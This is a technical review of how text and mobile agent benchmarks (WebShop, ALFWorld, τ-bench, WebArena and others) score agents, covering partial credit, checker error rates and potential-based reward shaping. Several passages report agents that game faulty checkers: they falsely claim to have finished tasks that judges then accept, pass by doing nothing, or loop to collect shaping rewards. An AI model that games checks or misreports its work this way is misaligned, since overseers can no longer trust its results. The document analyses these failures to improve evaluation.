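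Zhang and colleagues conclude that the single-turn format makes performance dramatically worse, which is true of the success rate but not of the mean reward. Their budget limited them to one run of each experiment, and with 150 tasks, the gap of about 9 percentage points in success rate could partly be due to chance. Treated as independent samples, the two success rates are about 1.6 standard errors apart.

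Mean reward and completion rate also diverge in other comparisons. Without worked examples, GPT-3.5 had a mean reward of 1.57 and completed 26% of the tasks. With four examples, its mean reward was slightly lower, at 1.55, but it completed 32%. On the question-answering tasks, LLaMA-2-70B and AgentLM-7B, a much smaller model trained to act as an agent, both had a mean reward of 1.34, but LLaMA-2-70B completed eight of the 40 tasks and AgentLM-7B completed none.

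Stage rewards help show why an agent fails. GPT-4 completed only three of the question-answering tasks, while GPT-3.5 completed eight. But GPT-4's mean reward was higher, at 1.65 against 1.58, so it was getting through the earlier stages, which the success rate alone doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues looked at its output and found that it often failed at the last stage because it put an extra line break before its answer, which broke the required format. Its low success rate therefore had little to do with its ability to use the app.

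Training an agent on these rewards would raise the same ambiguity. The single-turn agent would have a slightly higher total reward than the multi-turn one, so a training method that maximizes total reward would not favour the agent that finishes more tasks. Whether extra rewards for stages change which behaviour is best depends on how the designer adds them, which a later section covers.

### Stage rewards in other mobile environments

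The idea of paying for stages in mobile apps is older than Mobile-Env. *AppBuddy* (2021) trained agents on tasks such as adding a Wi-Fi network called "Starbucks" in the settings app. A reward for the finished task alone would have been extremely sparse, so the researchers also rewarded the agent for reaching certain screens on the way. Their total reward is

R = w_0 r_0 + w_1 r_1 + … + w_k r_k

Here r_k is the reward for completing the task, and the others are intermediate rewards. Each w is 1 when the agent reaches the corresponding state and 0 otherwise. Once the agent receives an intermediate reward, that reward's w stays at 0 for the rest of the episode. Without this rule, an agent could collect the same reward repeatedly by switching between two screens. X-LANCE's control over repeated signals can serve the same purpose.

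Some more recent work on mobile agents uses only the final result. *MobileRL* (2025), a framework for training agents on emulated phones, describes its feedback as sparse and visible only when the agent completes the task, and treats this as one of the main difficulties of training. *K^2-Agent* (2026) uses AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs real apps on an emulator and varies the details of each task between episodes. The feedback there is a success-or-failure result for the whole task. The agent's planner uses this result only to trigger revisions to its own knowledge, not as a reward for training.

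A single verdict is easier to define than stage rewards because the task designer has to describe only one result. For stage rewards, the designer must also choose the stages, write a rule for each and make sure that no rule gives a reward at the wrong time. This is manageable for the WikiHow tasks because they use a single app, and 16 templates cover all its stages. A benchmark with many different apps would need many more rules.

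MobileGym, a simulated phone environment from 2026, gives credit for progress in a different way. It compares the state of the phone after the episode with the expected state and computes the reward as

reward = success + progress − side effects − false completion

The agent loses reward for making unwanted changes and for declaring an unfinished task complete, neither of which the WikiHow rules penalize. The check happens after the episode, so the progress term is closer to WebShop's partial credit than to a stage reward.

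## How other text environments decide that a task is done, and how often they err

WebShop's checker compares a purchase with a hidden list of requirements, and Mobile-Env checks the phone for signs that the agent has completed a stage. Checkers in other text environments may inspect the state of a simulated house, progress through an experiment, a web page or a set of final files. When a program can't check the result, a language model judges it. All of these checkers make mistakes, and several recent studies have measured how many.

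### A goal condition in a simulated house

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns an existing set of tasks for simulated robots into text games, so each game has a 3D counterpart. The tasks are household ones, such as "put a hot potato on the countertop". The agent may have to move one or two objects, examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool something before putting it in its place.

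The software stores the state of the house as a list of facts. If the agent is standing at a closed microwave with a mug inside, the list is

at(player, microwave), in(mug, microwave), closed(microwave), openable(microwave)

The command "open microwave" replaces the fact closed(microwave) with open(microwave). The goal is a condition on such facts, so checking it takes almost no time and doesn't require interpreting text. The agent gets its reward when it completes the goal, and in the original experiments an episode ended after 50 steps.

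That reward is very sparse. Shridhar and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning with an agent that wrote its commands token by token. The chance of randomly generating a valid ten-token command was about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the agent learned almost nothing. They trained it to imitate an expert program instead. Today's language models can write valid commands from the start. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) train on ALFWorld with a single success-or-failure reward at the end.

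For evaluation, Shridhar and colleagues also report the share of goal conditions the agent meets. The potato task has three conditions: something is hot, a potato is on the countertop, and a hot potato is on the countertop. An agent that puts a cold potato there scores one third. In unfamiliar rooms of the 3D version, their agent completed 10% of the tasks but met 20% of the conditions.

The checker doesn't test anything that the goal or the list of facts leaves out. An agent isn't penalized for leaving the fridge open if the goal concerns only the potato. The text version also doesn't limit objects by size, so an agent can put a large pot in a small microwave. In unfamiliar rooms, the agent completed 35% of the tasks in text but only 26% in 3D, even with perfect object recognition and instant travel between places. Physical limits such as object size explain part of the gap.

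### Points for subgoals

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 tasks from the elementary school science curriculum, such as melting a substance or growing a plant. Each task has a few required goals, which are the same whatever method the agent uses, and between 2 and 15 optional subgoals. To melt ice, the agent must "focus on" the ice and then turn it into water. It can earn extra points by turning on the stove or warming the ice by 10 degrees.

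The "focus" command declares which object the agent intends to work on. It guards against accidental successes, which the WikiHow rules would count.

*Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games* (2023) describes an environment that returns a score and a completion flag after every action. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It builds a circuit with the fork and a light bulb, sees the bulb light up and puts the fork in the blue box, which stands for "conductive". Its score passes through 0.5 and 0.7 and reaches 1 when the fork is in the box.

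The final answer doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. An agent that already knows that metal conducts electricity can solve the fork task in fewer steps. Wang, Jansen and colleagues therefore added a version that uses an invented substance with random properties, so the agent has to do the experiment.

The choice of subgoals also affects the score. *AgentBoard* (2024) criticizes ScienceWorld for spacing its subgoals unevenly. If the first one is far from the starting point, an agent can make progress and still have a very low score. AgentBoard replaces these subgoals with observations that every successful agent must encounter. Some of ScienceWorld's original points are easy to get. In the task of finding a non-living thing, an agent that picked valid actions at random averaged 0.63, more than any of the trained agents.

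Text adventures written for people usually keep their own score. Jericho, an interface that lets agents play games such as *Zork*, uses the change in that score after each action as the reward. Researchers then don't have to write subgoals, but the points reflect what the game's designers wanted players to do and may be a poor measure of how much each step helped.

### A scripted test of a web page

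MiniWoB is a collection of small tasks on single web pages, such as clicking numbers in ascending order. A script in each page checks the result. The reward is 0 during the episode and between −1 and 1 at the end, according to *Reward*, a page of Farama's official documentation. Some tasks give partial rewards for partly correct answers.

The final number also depends on a setting called the reward processor. The default scales positive rewards by the time left on a timer. The raw reward leaves out the time penalty, and the binary reward leaves out partial credit as well, so it is always 1 or −1. The thresholded reward treats any partial reward at or above a chosen level as 1. The table shows two invented episodes that both finish with half the time left, assuming that the default multiplies the reward by the share of time remaining:

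| Reward processor | Fully correct answer | Partly correct answer, raw reward 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (default) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Raw | 1 | 0.8 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 |
| Thresholded at 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The partly correct episode counts as a success under one setting and a complete failure under another. Average rewards can also be misread. Under the binary reward, which Farama says most earlier publications used, an average of 0.5 means the agent succeeded in 75% of episodes, because each failure subtracts 1. The default reward also favours faster models over slower ones that make the same clicks.

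A script like this takes little compute to run, but it only tests what its author thought of. It can also go out of date if the task uses live websites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 13 of 46 problems in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a set of tasks on a virtual computer, had broken because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured success rate in that section by 28 percentage points.

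### A comparison of final files or records

In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and using tools to change records, for instance to cancel a flight. According to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the τ²-bench checker can compare the final database with the one that a reference solution would leave behind. Depending on the task, it may also check for certain tool calls or for required information in the agent's messages.

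Checkers for office and programming tasks inspect files in a similar way. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) train agents that edit documents, write code and run programs in a workspace. The checker examines the workspace after the agent stops, and the whole episode gets one reward. The checker can be a simple program, but every attempt needs its own copy of the environment, so Song and colleagues create a temporary one and delete it afterwards.

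An agent cannot pass a comparison of final states just by claiming to have done the task. If it writes that it has cancelled a booking but has not, the booking will still be in the database.

But as with many WikiHow stages, some requirements leave no trace in the final state. One τ²-bench task requires the agent to verify a bank customer's identity. Zhang, Bai and colleagues took a correct attempt and removed only the tool call that records the verification. The customer still gave a date of birth and an address in the conversation, but the checker rejected the attempt because the database had no record of the check. If the task did not record verification in the database, comparing databases could not have told the two attempts apart.

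Zhu and colleagues recommend three precautions. The checker should accept every final state that a correct solution could produce. It should also check things the agent was supposed to leave alone. And the required state should be complex enough that an agent can't reach it by a trivial or random change.

### A judgment by a language model

A report, a presentation or an answer to an open question often has no single correct final state. Researchers then ask a language model to judge the result, giving it the task, the result and usually a rubric (a list of criteria). The reward arrives after the episode and requires at least one more model call, but the judge can recognize a good answer even when the wording is unexpected.

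Judges tend to believe what the agent says about its own work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had found the right product, and the judge agreed. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after adding it to the cart, and the judge stated that the agent had bought it.

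Verdicts can also change for no good reason. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the judge that compares answers with lists of factual claims in MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark. They submitted identical input twice for each of 500 tasks, at the setting meant to minimize randomness, and the verdict changed on 72. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed numbers off by 4% on 100 tasks and passed numbers off by 6% on 40.

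### How often checkers reject correct work

The WebShop study described earlier rescored human shoppers' purchases by hand. Lù and colleagues did a similar but larger check on agents. They collected 1,302 trajectories from four language models on five sets of web tasks, and six experts judged whether each attempt had succeeded. On a sample that two experts labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time, so a few apparent checker errors may be matters of opinion.

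Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the checker accepted. The official rule-based checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the successful attempts. No language model judge had a precision above 70%, but the most precise one, based on GPT-4o, had a recall of 83.1%.

Some rejections were clearly wrong. An agent asked to name the national park closest to Maine's largest city answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The checker rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name by itself.

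Such errors can change which agent looks better. These are the success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of realistic websites:

| Agent | Experts | Rule-based checker | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules score every agent too low and the judge scores every agent too high. Both rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, contrary to the experts' ranking, so averaging the rules' and judge's scores would not have fixed the order. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer judges may do better.

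*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure that looks much lower. In an audit of 150 attempts that official checkers had marked as failures, the agent had in fact succeeded in 10.7%. In another 4.7% the task was broken, for example because a search engine blocked the agent with a test meant to keep out bots. Two language models reviewed all 150 attempts, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including every case on which the models disagreed.

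The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. If agents complete 25 of 100 tasks, then at the recall and precision that Lù and colleagues measured, the rules accept 14 of these successes, reject the other 11, and accept about 3 failures. The rules therefore report 83 failures, and 11 of those reports (13%) are wrong. Because agents fail most of the tasks, a checker can miss nearly half of all successes and still usually be right when it reports a failure.

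Dong and colleagues also compared types of checker. WebArena's checks of answers and pages wrongly rejected 5 of 23 attempts, and OSWorld's checks of the computer's final state wrongly rejected 8 of 57. WorkArena's checks of records in business software gave no wrong verdicts in 24 cases, but with so few cases the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

When a checker rejects correct work, its error is easy to mistake for the agent's. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a set of programming tasks, reports 28 defects in its own checkers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

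### How often checkers accept failed work

An audit of failures, like that of Dong and colleagues, can't find failed work that a checker accepted. Another approach is to submit bad work on purpose, as Zhu and colleagues did on τ-bench with an agent that does nothing. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the right result is an unchanged database. The idle agent therefore passed 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Seven of the ten benchmarks in the study had checkers that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded.

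Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested τ²-bench more systematically. They altered the reference solutions to make near misses, by leaving out a step or slightly changing a value, and harmless variants, for instance by adding a tool call that only reads data. The checker correctly accepted every harmless variant. But on 33 of 146 tasks it also accepted at least one near miss, and on those tasks it rejected only 53% of near misses on average. On another 24 tasks, comparing databases could not distinguish a correct attempt from doing nothing, and 23 of these tasks had no other check.

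They also audited four other benchmarks whose checkers are programs:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed checker error |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 57 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 33 | 6 |
| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 |

Nearly all of these are cases of accepting incomplete or wrong work, although some of those in Agents' Last Exam are cases of rejecting correct work. One of its checkers compared only totals, so it gave full marks to a data-processing job that had assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer". Another looked for five text patterns in the agent's code and passed an analysis that used random numbers in place of the patients' survival times.

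The table shows how many tasks have a gap in their checker, not how often agents' bad attempts pass because of one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues designed bad attempts to probe the checkers, while Lù and colleagues used whatever attempts the agents made. This difference is one reason some studies find checkers too strict and others too lenient.

A checker's errors also depend on its design. A checker that compares an answer with one reference tends to reject valid alternatives, while one that tests a few properties accepts any answer that has them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports this pattern across 58 studies, most of them about mathematics and programming. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers hardly ever accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, while program tests mostly err by accepting faulty code.

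Checkers written by language models tend to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, checkers written by Zhang, Bai and colleagues' own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) traces such rejections to requirements that were never in the task, such as a ban on a format that the task permitted. In some cases, the model had tested its checker only on solutions that met the invented requirement.

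Testing a checker on both good and bad work before using it catches some of these problems. *EngiWorld* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, requires each checker to accept the reference solution and valid alternatives and to reject flawed submissions. In the paper's audit, the checkers accepted all 85 alternative solutions and rejected all 21 empty submissions. Near misses would have been a harder test than empty submissions.

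### What an agent learns from a faulty checker

In training, a wrong verdict becomes a wrong reward. Let ρ⁺ be the share of failed attempts that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of successful attempts that it rejects. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a successful attempt earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a failed one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is the share of successes a checker accepts minus the share of failures it accepts, so a perfect checker has J = 1. If a checker rejects 44% of successes and accepts 5% of failures, J is 0.51, and the average difference in reward between success and failure is about half what a perfect checker would give. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about success, and below 0 failures earn more on average than successes.

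A model can still learn a lot from rewards that contain random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics training set. The model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a test, compared with 76% after training on correct rewards. But a different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. These results also come from single answers to mathematics questions. A long agent episode provides fewer rewards for training, so errors have less chance to average out.

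Checker errors in agent environments often follow a pattern that an agent can learn. If the checker rejects "Acadia National Park" whenever it is part of a sentence, the agent will learn to reply with bare names, which does little harm. The errors on the impossible airline requests are more harmful, because an agent that silently does nothing gets the same reward as one that looks up the fare rules and explains to the customer why the ticket can't be changed.

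Accepting failed work is generally more harmful than rejecting correct work. Wrong rejections can slow learning, but wrong acceptances can reinforce the failures (*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, 2026). In a programming experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, two sets of noisy rewards had the same J of 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards, 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections, and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

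A checker's error rate can also change as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so an audit done before training may overestimate how well the checker performs by the end.

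## When partial credit and full success come apart

Suppose an agent is looking for WebShop's black-and-blue sneaker and has opened a pair that is waterproof, soft-soled and cheap enough but not sold in that colour. Buying it now earns 0.75. If the agent searches on instead, it makes a perfect purchase 60% of the time and one worth 0.25 the rest of the time, so its average reward is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70

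An agent that maximizes its average reward buys the sneaker now, even though it then can't complete the task, while one that maximizes its success rate keeps searching.

More generally, let q be the reward for buying now, f the reward after a failed search and c the chance that searching on ends in a perfect purchase. Searching on has the higher average reward only if

c > (q − f) / (1 − f)

In the example, c would have to exceed two thirds. If only perfect purchases pay, any chance above zero is enough.

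The example assumes that the agent loses the 0.75 item when it moves on. If the agent could return to that item after a failed search, continuing to search would earn 0.90 on average, and the conflict would disappear. Discounting can restore the conflict. With γ = 0.9 and four extra steps, the 0.90 is worth only 0.59 when the agent chooses, so buying the 0.75 item immediately is better again.

### The WebShop experiments of 2022

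As mentioned earlier, the score of Yao and colleagues' imitation agent rose after reinforcement learning, but its success rate did not. The agent also became quicker to buy and worse at choosing options:

| | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 59.9 | 62.4 | 82.1 |
| Success rate | 29.1% | 28.7% | 59.6% |
| Option score | 45.2 | 38.9 | 73.9 |
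| Average length in states | 9.4 | 4.8 | 11.3 |

The option score is the percentage of required options that the agent selected. It fell by 6.3 points, while the scores for attributes, product type and price all rose. One request was for white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. The agent searched once, opened an item and bought it without choosing a size or colour, earning a reward of 0.2. A human shopper searched a second time with a shorter query, chose both options and earned a reward of 1.

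The success rate fell by only 2 tasks in 500, which is too few to mean anything. In a separate set of three runs, the imitation agent's success rate had a spread of 2.4 points. Even the 2.5-point gain in score is only a little larger than the 1.9-point spread in score between those runs. Reinforcement learning probably left the success rate about where it was and made the agent worse at choosing options.

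The same pattern appeared when Yao and colleagues tested the agents on real websites. On Amazon, reinforcement learning raised the score from 61.5 to 65.9, but success fell from 27% to 25% and the option score from 53.7 to 47.0. On eBay, the score rose from 58.2 to 62.3, success stayed at 21%, and the option score fell from 52.3 to 39.5. The agents were trained in WebShop, so these results show that the behavior carried over to other shops, but not that a new training run would reproduce it.

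The 2022 agents were also poorly equipped to keep searching, because they chose each action from the current page alone. Giving the imitation agent one earlier page and its last five actions lowered its score to 57.3. In another of the paper's examples, a human shopper looked at several pillow covers and returned to the first one. An agent that can't do this has more reason to buy the item it is currently viewing.

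Yao and colleagues conclude that the agent explored too little and suggest rewarding exploration. The partial-credit reward may have contributed, since it gives credit for a quick result that is almost right. But they did not train a second agent with a reward for full success alone, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method.

A fixed rule of buying the first search result shows how much partial credit an agent can get with almost no work. The rule never chooses an option, so it fails every task that requires one. Its failed purchases still earned 0.40 on average, compared with 0.47 for the failed purchases of the agent trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the trained agent's credit on failed tasks was therefore not evidence of skill.

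### An additive and a multiplicative reward

To find out how much the reward matters, researchers have to train the same model on different rewards. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ShopSimulator*, did this in a Chinese store modelled on WebShop, with products from the shopping site Taobao. Their "loose" reward follows WebShop's formula and adds up the requirements. Their "strict" reward multiplies them. In the notation used earlier for WebShop,

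loose = r_type × (a + o + p) / (A + O + 1)

strict = r_type × (a / A) × (o / O) × p

One of their sample requests is for genuine unisex badminton shoes with cushioning and wear resistance, in blue and white, size 40, for at most 550 yuan. Counted as four attributes, two options and a price limit, the two formulas give these rewards for a product of the right type:

| Purchase | Loose reward | Strict reward |
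|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 1 |
| One attribute missing | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Wrong size | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| Wrong size and wrong colour | 0.71 | 0 |
| Correct shoes, but over the price limit | 0.86 | 0 |

The strict reward still gives partial credit, but it drops to zero if the purchase misses every requirement of one kind. The sneaker in the opening example lacks its only required option, so its strict reward is zero and the agent should keep searching.

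The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on each reward in four settings. The settings varied in whether the simulated customer stated the request at once or revealed it in conversation, and in whether the agent received a profile of the customer's preferences.

| Setting | Success before training | Success, trained on loose | Success, trained on strict | Loose score, trained on loose | Loose score, trained on strict |
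|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 14.1% | 28.1% | 30.2% | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| Conversation | 6.5% | 18.6% | 22.3% | 49.6 | 53.9 |
| Single request with profile | 17.2% | 33.0% | 38.4% | 66.9 | 69.1 |
| Conversation with profile | 13.6% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 63.2 | 64.0 |

Training on the strict reward gave a success rate 2 to 5 points higher in three settings and made practically no difference in the fourth. Wang and colleagues describe the strict reward as consistently better, which is true of the average rewards but not quite of the success rates. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

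The last two columns are more surprising, because the agents trained on the strict reward also earned more of the loose reward in all four settings. The agents trained on the loose reward had therefore not learned to maximize it. Settling for near misses, as in the sneaker example, does not by itself explain this result, because it should have given those agents the higher loose scores. The strict reward seems to have been easier to learn from in the 200 training steps available.

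Wang and colleagues think the strict reward focuses training on the requirement the agent handles worst. Option matching did improve, for example from 42% to 47% for single requests with a profile. The experiment supports using the strict reward in practice, but it does not show that agents trained on partial credit deliberately give up perfect purchases.

A further run in the same setting shows that the success rate can rise a lot while the loose score barely changes. The researchers first trained the model to imitate successful attempts by GPT-4.1 and then used the strict reward. Compared with the strict reward alone, this raised the success rate from 38.4% to 57.3%, but the loose score only from 69.1 to 71.5. The new agent bought something in 83% of episodes, down from 97%, and episodes without a purchase received no reward. But 69% of its purchases were perfect, up from 39%.

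Partial credit can encourage agents to buy too early, but they can also do so without any training on these rewards. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the mistakes of Claude 4 Sonnet, which they prompted but did not train. Nearly 80% of its buying mistakes were purchases made without confirming important details or after the customer had said no.

### Scores and success rates in 2025 and 2026

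Agents trained more recently do far better on WebShop. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, compared many training methods, including GRPO, CAPO and their own method, SCALE. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, reported similar results with another method. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two figures:

| Agent | Score | Success rate | Average reward of failed episodes |
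|---|---|---|---|
| First-result rule, 2022 | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, 2022 | 62.4 | 28.7% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions only | 42.5 | 35.9% | 0.10 |
| GRPO, 7 billion parameters | 79.3 | 66.1% | 0.39 |
| CAPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 86.4 | 76.6% | 0.42 |
| SCALE, 1.5 billion parameters | 85.3 | 78.1% | 0.33 |
| SCALE, 7 billion parameters | 92.7 | 83.8% | 0.55 |
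| Du and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 92.5 | 82.6% | 0.57 |

The gap between score and success rate has shrunk from 34 points for the best-scoring agent of 2022 to about 9 or 10 for the best recent ones, mainly because agents fail less often. Failed attempts still earn about as much partial credit as they did in 2022, or slightly more.

The two measures still rank agents differently. Among the smaller models, CAPO has the higher score and SCALE the higher success rate. But the differences are only 1.1 and 1.5 points, and success rates for another method in the same size class had a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

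Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than the rule that buys the first result, yet it completed nearly four times as many tasks. Its failed episodes averaged only 0.10, perhaps because many ended without a purchase. The two results may come from different versions of the store, but they show that ranking by score can put an agent with no shopping ability above one that completes a third of its tasks.

Differences between versions also make it hard to state a current record. Jung and colleagues tested on all 500 of the original test requests, and none of their agents succeeded on more than about 48%. Their models had 2 and 4 billion parameters, so model size alone does not explain why a model with 1.5 billion reached 78% elsewhere. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) uses the same training software as Liu and colleagues and loads the small store with 1,000 products, where searching is easier. A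 difference in store size could explain much of such a gap.

Many of the recent studies avoid the conflict in training by rewarding only success. Li and colleagues, Du and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* all do this.

Recent agents also finish quickly, but this doesn't mean they are giving up. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop from 37% to over 85%, while the average number of actions fell from more than 7 to about 4. In 2022, by contrast, episodes became shorter but success did not improve. Episode length is therefore informative only alongside the success rate.

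### What partial credit is good for

The main argument for partial credit is that a model learns nothing from a success-only reward when every attempt fails. Many current training methods compare a group of attempts at the same task, often eight, and reinforce those that scored above the group's average. If all eight fail and score 0, none is above average, so there is nothing to reinforce. With partial credit, the eight failures might score anywhere from 0 to 0.75, and training can reinforce the better ones.

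How often this happens depends on the starting model. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model in the comparison by Liu and colleagues made a perfect purchase in 5.2% of tasks. If every task were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail in

(1 − 0.052)⁸ ≈ 65%

of the groups. The true share would be higher, because real tasks differ in difficulty and the hardest ones fail almost every time. At a success rate of 1% the figure is 92%, and at 50% it is only 0.4%, so the problem largely disappears as the agent improves.

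Two studies of other tasks report this difficulty. *Shop-R1* (2025) trained a model to predict a human shopper's next action. With a success-only reward and no prior imitation, the model predicted the exact action in 1.01% of cases. Imitation followed by the same reward reached 16.55%, slightly less than imitation alone. This is a harsh test, because a shopper could type many reasonable search queries and only one counts as correct. WebShop, by contrast, accepts any product that meets the requirements.

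*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) covers agents that collect several pieces of information from the web. Under an exact-match reward, these agents earn nothing if a single field is wrong, so the researchers trained them with partial credit for correct answers, valid formatting and productive use of tools. They acknowledge the risk of specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. For instance, valid formatting is much easier to achieve than a correct answer.

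Imitation can also get training started, and partial credit alone is not always enough. When Yao and colleagues skipped imitation and used reinforcement learning from the beginning, their agent did worse than the first-result rule, even though the reward gave partial credit.

Du and colleagues used a success-only reward but made the first tasks easier by starting the agent near the end of a known successful attempt. They moved the starting point back as the agent improved. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually reached a success rate of 80.2%. The method needs a successful example for each of these tasks and an environment that can restart from the middle of an episode. The agent still learns nothing when all the sampled attempts fail.

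Another advantage of partial credit is that it reduces the effect of a checker's mistakes. If WebShop's checker fails to match a synonym in an otherwise perfect purchase with four requirements, the partial-credit reward falls from 1 to 0.75. A success-only reward falls from 1 to 0, so the purchase counts as a complete failure in training. The strict reward can be just as severe if the unmatched word was the goal's only attribute.

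Partial credit is also the right goal if it matches what the customer wants. Someone who would keep the sneakers in another colour may prefer a guaranteed near miss to a risky search for an exact match. However, WebShop's formula weights every requirement equally, even though a customer may accept the wrong colour but not the wrong size.

One compromise is to keep partial credit but make it much smaller than the reward for success. *From History to State* (2026) gives 3.0 for a perfect WebShop purchase, 0.15 for each required option the agent selects and another 0.10 once it has selected them all. Leaving aside the penalties for errors, buying the sneakers in the wrong colour would earn 0. Continuing to search would earn at least 0.6 × 3.25 = 1.95 on average, so the agent has good reason to continue. The agent receives the small rewards along the way, so it keeps them even if it never makes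 a perfect purchase.

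## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

Intermediate rewards can guide a shopping agent long before its first perfect purchase, but they can also give it a reason not to buy. Suppose a shopping environment gives a reward of 1 for a perfect purchase and 0.1 each time the agent opens the page of a relevant item. The agent can repeatedly open the item and return to the results, collecting another 0.1 each time it opens the page. Without discounting or a step limit, the total reward it can collect this way has no upper limit, whereas a purchase ends the episode.

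Discounting makes the total finite but may not remove the incentive to loop. With γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth about 5.0 from the results page, while opening the item, choosing the option and buying is worth 1.08. A step limit doesn't remove the incentive either. With WebShop's limit of 15 actions and no discounting, the best plan is to open the same item six times and then buy it, which earns 1.6 instead of the 1.1 for opening it once.

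In an early case, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their 1998 account.

Language models can make the same mistake when they write reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward functions for small grid worlds, including one where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function for this task gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time.

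### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping that makes such loops worthless. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s' is

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves to a less promising one. If the item page has a potential of 0.1, the results page has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9, then opening the item earns 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09. Going back earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is discounted to −0.09 because it comes one step later, so the two rewards cancel.

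The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. For three steps, from s_0 to s_3, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0) + γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1) + γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2)

The terms γΦ(s_1) and γ²Φ(s_2) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves γ³Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_0). For an episode of N steps, the sum is

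γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so the shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and the best policy for the shaped reward is also best for the task reward.

This is the four-step shirt purchase again, with a potential of 0.1 for the item page and 0 everywhere else:

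| Step | Action | Task reward | Potential after the action | Extra reward F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | open an item | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | choose the option | 0 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 3 | buy | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
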